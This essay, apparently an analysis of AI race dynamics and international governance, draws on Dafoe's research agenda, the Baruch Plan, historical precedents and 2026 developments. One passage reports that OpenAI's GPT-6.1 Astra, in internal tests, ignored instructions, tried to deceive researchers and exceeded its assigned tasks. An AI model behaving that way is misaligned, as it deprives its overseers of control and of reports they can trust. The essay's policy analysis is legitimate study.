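Some critics object to the language of racing. Mecklin, in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, introduces a 2019 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the subject. He finds the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleading because AI is many technologies, and probably most of their uses aren't military. One contributor, Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge, argues that competition across every sector of several economies isn't really an arms race. She warns that describing it in military terms could lead to policies that increase rivalry and make conflict more likely. Another contributor, the cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak, also rejects the label, but she sees AI as speeding up an existing contest between China and the United States.

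Dafoe knew about this concern. In the agenda, he asks how far policymakers and the public already think in terms of a race, and cites a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric and risks of an AI race.

Dafoe's definition of a race requires only large gains from being ahead, which a company trying to win a market can have without any weapons. The critics are right that "arms race" is a poor description of most AI development, but using a different term wouldn't remove those gains.

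Talk of an arms race could still increase the danger by making two countries more afraid of losing to each other, even if neither becomes more capable. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a margin of 0.4 chooses safety of 0.8 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.4 when enmity is 1.

Public feeling can also start a race that officials don't want. Dafoe gives the example of Sputnik, the first satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in 1957. American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch wasn't very significant. Within months, Sputnik still redirected American technology policy and led to the creation of the research agency that became DARPA. Dafoe thought the closest equivalent in AI by 2018 was AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, though mostly for people in countries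 such as China, Japan and South Korea.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has clearly sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluators spent 11 weeks studying internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

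When progress is twice as fast, a three-month delay for caution gives up as much of it as a six-month delay used to, though the speed itself doesn't show that Anthropic has cut corners. And if AI does a growing share of the research, the company with the best model also has the best AI for doing research, so a small lead could grow. Both effects make being first more valuable.

Competition has already limited transparency. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. But a company that cared only about winning would hardly have given METR access, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

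METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company in a hurry has a reason to interpret an ambiguous threshold in its own favor, though outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest disagreement.

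OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that racing makes AI less safe. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes a company releasing models "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna all appearing in September. GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, but in internal tests it reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI dropped the planned October release after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

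OpenAI's decision to hold back the model shows that competition doesn't always override caution. But a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too. OpenAI had also launched a strong model that same month, so waiting was easier than it would have been for a company that had fallen behind. A company would find it much harder to hold back a model with a flaw that customers wouldn't notice, especially if it needed that model to catch up.

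## What international arrangements could prevent or end an AI race?

A company or country that would lose too much by being careful alone might still agree to be careful if its rivals did the same. In the interview, Dafoe hopes to learn from the governance of nuclear technology, biotechnology and aviation, even though unambiguous successes are rare. He says the lessons may not apply well to AI because it involves different countries and private actors, and considerably broader stakes. The one failure he names is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

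### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and a group of State Department consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked out how the country might give them up. They didn't think inspections alone could stop a country from secretly building weapons, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every facility that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

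Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, made this scheme more hawkish. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

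The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It required all countries to destroy their atomic weapons within three months, when only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators. That December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was enough to defeat the plan because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

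Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

One of those causes would also affect an agreement on AI. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans that no secret bomb project existed would also have given them a list of targets. Similarly, a country that wants to prove it isn't training a forbidden AI system may have to reveal what it is training instead, and its rivals would like to have that information.

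### How good are the precedents?

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) takes a more favourable view of the historical record and considers the governance of nuclear technology and the Internet mostly successful. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Nobody has used one in war since 1945.

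This doesn't really contradict Dafoe, who was talking about *unambiguous* successes. Vermeer himself says that Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably helped weapons spread, although it also produced much of today's non-proliferation system. The non-proliferation treaty came in 1968, long after the superpowers had built thousands of bombs. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for preventing the spread of dangerous AI than for stopping a race between the leaders.

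Vermeer's other two cases are encryption and genetic engineering. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. Determined users still got it, American software companies lost sales, and the weaker versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

Early efforts to govern genetic engineering were more promising. In the 1970s, scientists worldwide paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until researchers agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. The field was small, and its members broadly agreed on the risks. By 2018 it had more researchers, more money and harder ethical questions. That year, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created gene-edited babies, which violated his country's rules.

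Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance is the best guide.
- If it poses little risk, governments can leave most of the work to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap, shared norms among researchers may work better than aggressive controls, which could fail as they did with encryption.

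In 2026, training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But a trained model is a file, and once its developer publishes the weights, it is hard to control, much like encryption software. An agreement to slow the race would therefore have to cover training, because it could do little about models people had already downloaded.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Once a country can strike back after any surprise attack, extra bombs add little to its security, which gives rivals a natural place to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

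### From norms to institutions

In the agenda, Dafoe lists the political remedies for an AI race from least to most formal. Norms are shared understandings about which visible actions are unacceptable and what will happen to anyone who takes them. They can arise without formal agreement, but they tend to be crude. Diplomatic agreements ("soft law") and treaties are more detailed and usually work better, but they are harder to achieve. An institution such as the World Trade Organization adds a permanent staff who can settle unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce the rules. Dafoe says cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and ends with institutions.

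The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slow international negotiations can be. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They didn't commit to making it binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

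Seven countries, none of them a major military power, wanted to launch negotiations on a rulebook: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. Baruch's plan would have removed this kind of veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Keeping the veto gives the great powers less reason to stay away, but it also lets them weaken the result.

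### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe also considers giving a third party part of the responsibility for preventing or ending an AI race. His four models for this third party range from an agency that only writes standards to one that controls the technology.

| Body | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | Set safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance | It has no power over a developer that ignores them |
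| Inspection agency | Also check compliance, rule on violations and authorise sanctions | It needs access to secrets, and states may not want to punish a powerful violator |
| Enforcement body | Also make states comply, using its own capabilities | It would have to be strong enough to coerce the United States and China |
| Development authority | Control the dangerous technology itself, with a global monopoly | Great powers would have to give up a strategic technology, and anyone who captured the authority would have no rival |

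Dafoe calls the standards agency "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". He is much less sure that great powers would give up enough control for the stronger versions. He says any of these bodies would need careful design to reassure powerful countries and keep its staff competent and well motivated.

The danger of capture is greatest with a development authority. It would exist partly to prevent AI-powered tyranny, but a dictator who took it over would control the most powerful AI in the world. A majority of its members could also use it against the rest. Dafoe lists the usual protections, including elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and the division of power, and asks what is known about building a government that can't become totalitarian. These protections have sometimes failed within countries, and a global authority would have no outside power to correct it.

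Fear of capture could also stop countries from creating such a body. In 1946, a Soviet physicist advising his country's delegation warned that any international control organisation would probably be American in reality. Oppenheimer's group hoped to calm such fears by spreading the nuclear plants among countries. That would work less well for AI, because anyone who seized a single data centre could copy the model and run it elsewhere.

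### Is cooperation more likely than in 2018?

The agenda lists six conditions that make international cooperation on transformative AI more likely. Dafoe thought AI did worse than other fields on four of them.

| Cooperation is more likely when | Dafoe's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in a deal | Potentially good, if they come to see an unrestricted race as an existential risk and cooperation as hugely beneficial |
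| They otherwise trust each other | Fairly good, because China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship compared with rivals in other arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Poor |
| Compliance is easy, public and quick to verify | Poor, though new technology might help |
| One side's cheating does the other little harm | Poor, though new technology might help |
| Neither side gains much by cheating | Poor |

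**Interest in a deal.** The people who build AI have become much more willing to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

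In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

But a treaty needs the support of governments, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He used the term for companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. The objection is partly convincing against compulsory testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which would most set back whichever company had the strongest new model.

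A 90-day wait would also use up a three-month lead, so American companies could accept it more easily if Chinese companies had to wait too. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that a domestic fight could make an international deal harder to reach. In 1946, atomic scientists were the main lobby for international control, but they spent much of their energy arguing over whether civilians or the military should run the American atomic programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think this argument probably also made international control a more partisan issue.

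Dafoe's optimism about trust between the United States and China is harder to justify now. His claim was modest even in 2018, since he was comparing their relationship with other arms races, and he mentions Trump's trade war elsewhere in the agenda. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) described cooperation between the two countries on AI as "tentative and narrow". The most concrete aim of that cooperation was to stop autonomous weapons from starting a conflict by accident. The United States has since tightened its chip controls.

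Rivals can still make deals. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, during the Cold War. The main effect of distrust is that each side must be able to check the other's compliance.

Verification has made real progress, though so far only with companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

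This partly answers the problem of 1946, because an inspector can look at secret material and publish only the conclusions. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But the companies agreed to have these evaluators and could send them away, which a bank can't do with its examiners. An agreement between states would also need inspectors whom both the US and Chinese governments trusted, and a suspicious government might most want to see the details that were redacted.

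Faster progress makes cheating on an agreement more dangerous. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, inspectors visit every eight months, and the other side needs three months to respond. Even if the project starts the day after a visit, the other side can respond by month 11. If AI research becomes twice as fast, the project needs only six months, and inspections have to be less than three months apart. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled makes this a practical concern. The reward for cheating may also be growing, now that a small lead could become a large one.

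Dafoe thought a simple, stable agreement would attract the most support. Amodei's waiting period is simple, but lawmakers would have to define a "much stronger" model. Compliance with a limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, though better algorithms could make the limit outdated.

These changes probably make a treaty to limit the race less likely than it looked in 2018, though a shock could change that quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. By 1946, Hiroshima and the Second World War had produced both conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments need to act.

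### One strong institution or several?

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI raises too many different problems for a single body. It predicts a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with no overall authority, like the one for climate change. Some of these bodies would include every country, while others would admit only a few allies or give companies a seat. They could start work without waiting for a treaty. However, some problems may belong to no institution, and a country that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or set up its own.

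Kerry and colleagues also oppose centralisation as premature. They compare good AI governance to the Internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. When several bodies work on the same problem, governments can see which approach succeeds.

The comparison works well for sharing research or writing technical standards, where one success is enough. It works badly for stopping a race, because a reckless developer needs only one country that will let it operate, just as a message needs only one open route to arrive. Overlapping bodies could leave such a gap even if most of them were excellent. Kerry and colleagues recognise part of this problem, saying that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

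Dafoe, who had moved to Google DeepMind by then, contributed to a plan for several institutions himself. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, consider four:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which could identify where international efforts would help most, if it avoided becoming politicised
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards and possibly monitor compliance
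- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack access
- an AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers together but would need access to companies' models

These proposals are more modest than the strongest options in the agenda, since none of the four bodies would have a monopoly on advanced AI. The Collaborative could give poorer countries a reason to accept the Governance Organization's standards. But Atoms for Peace offered the same bargain, and it probably helped nuclear weapons spread. The Collaborative could reduce this risk by letting countries use its models remotely, because it could then cut off a country that misused them.
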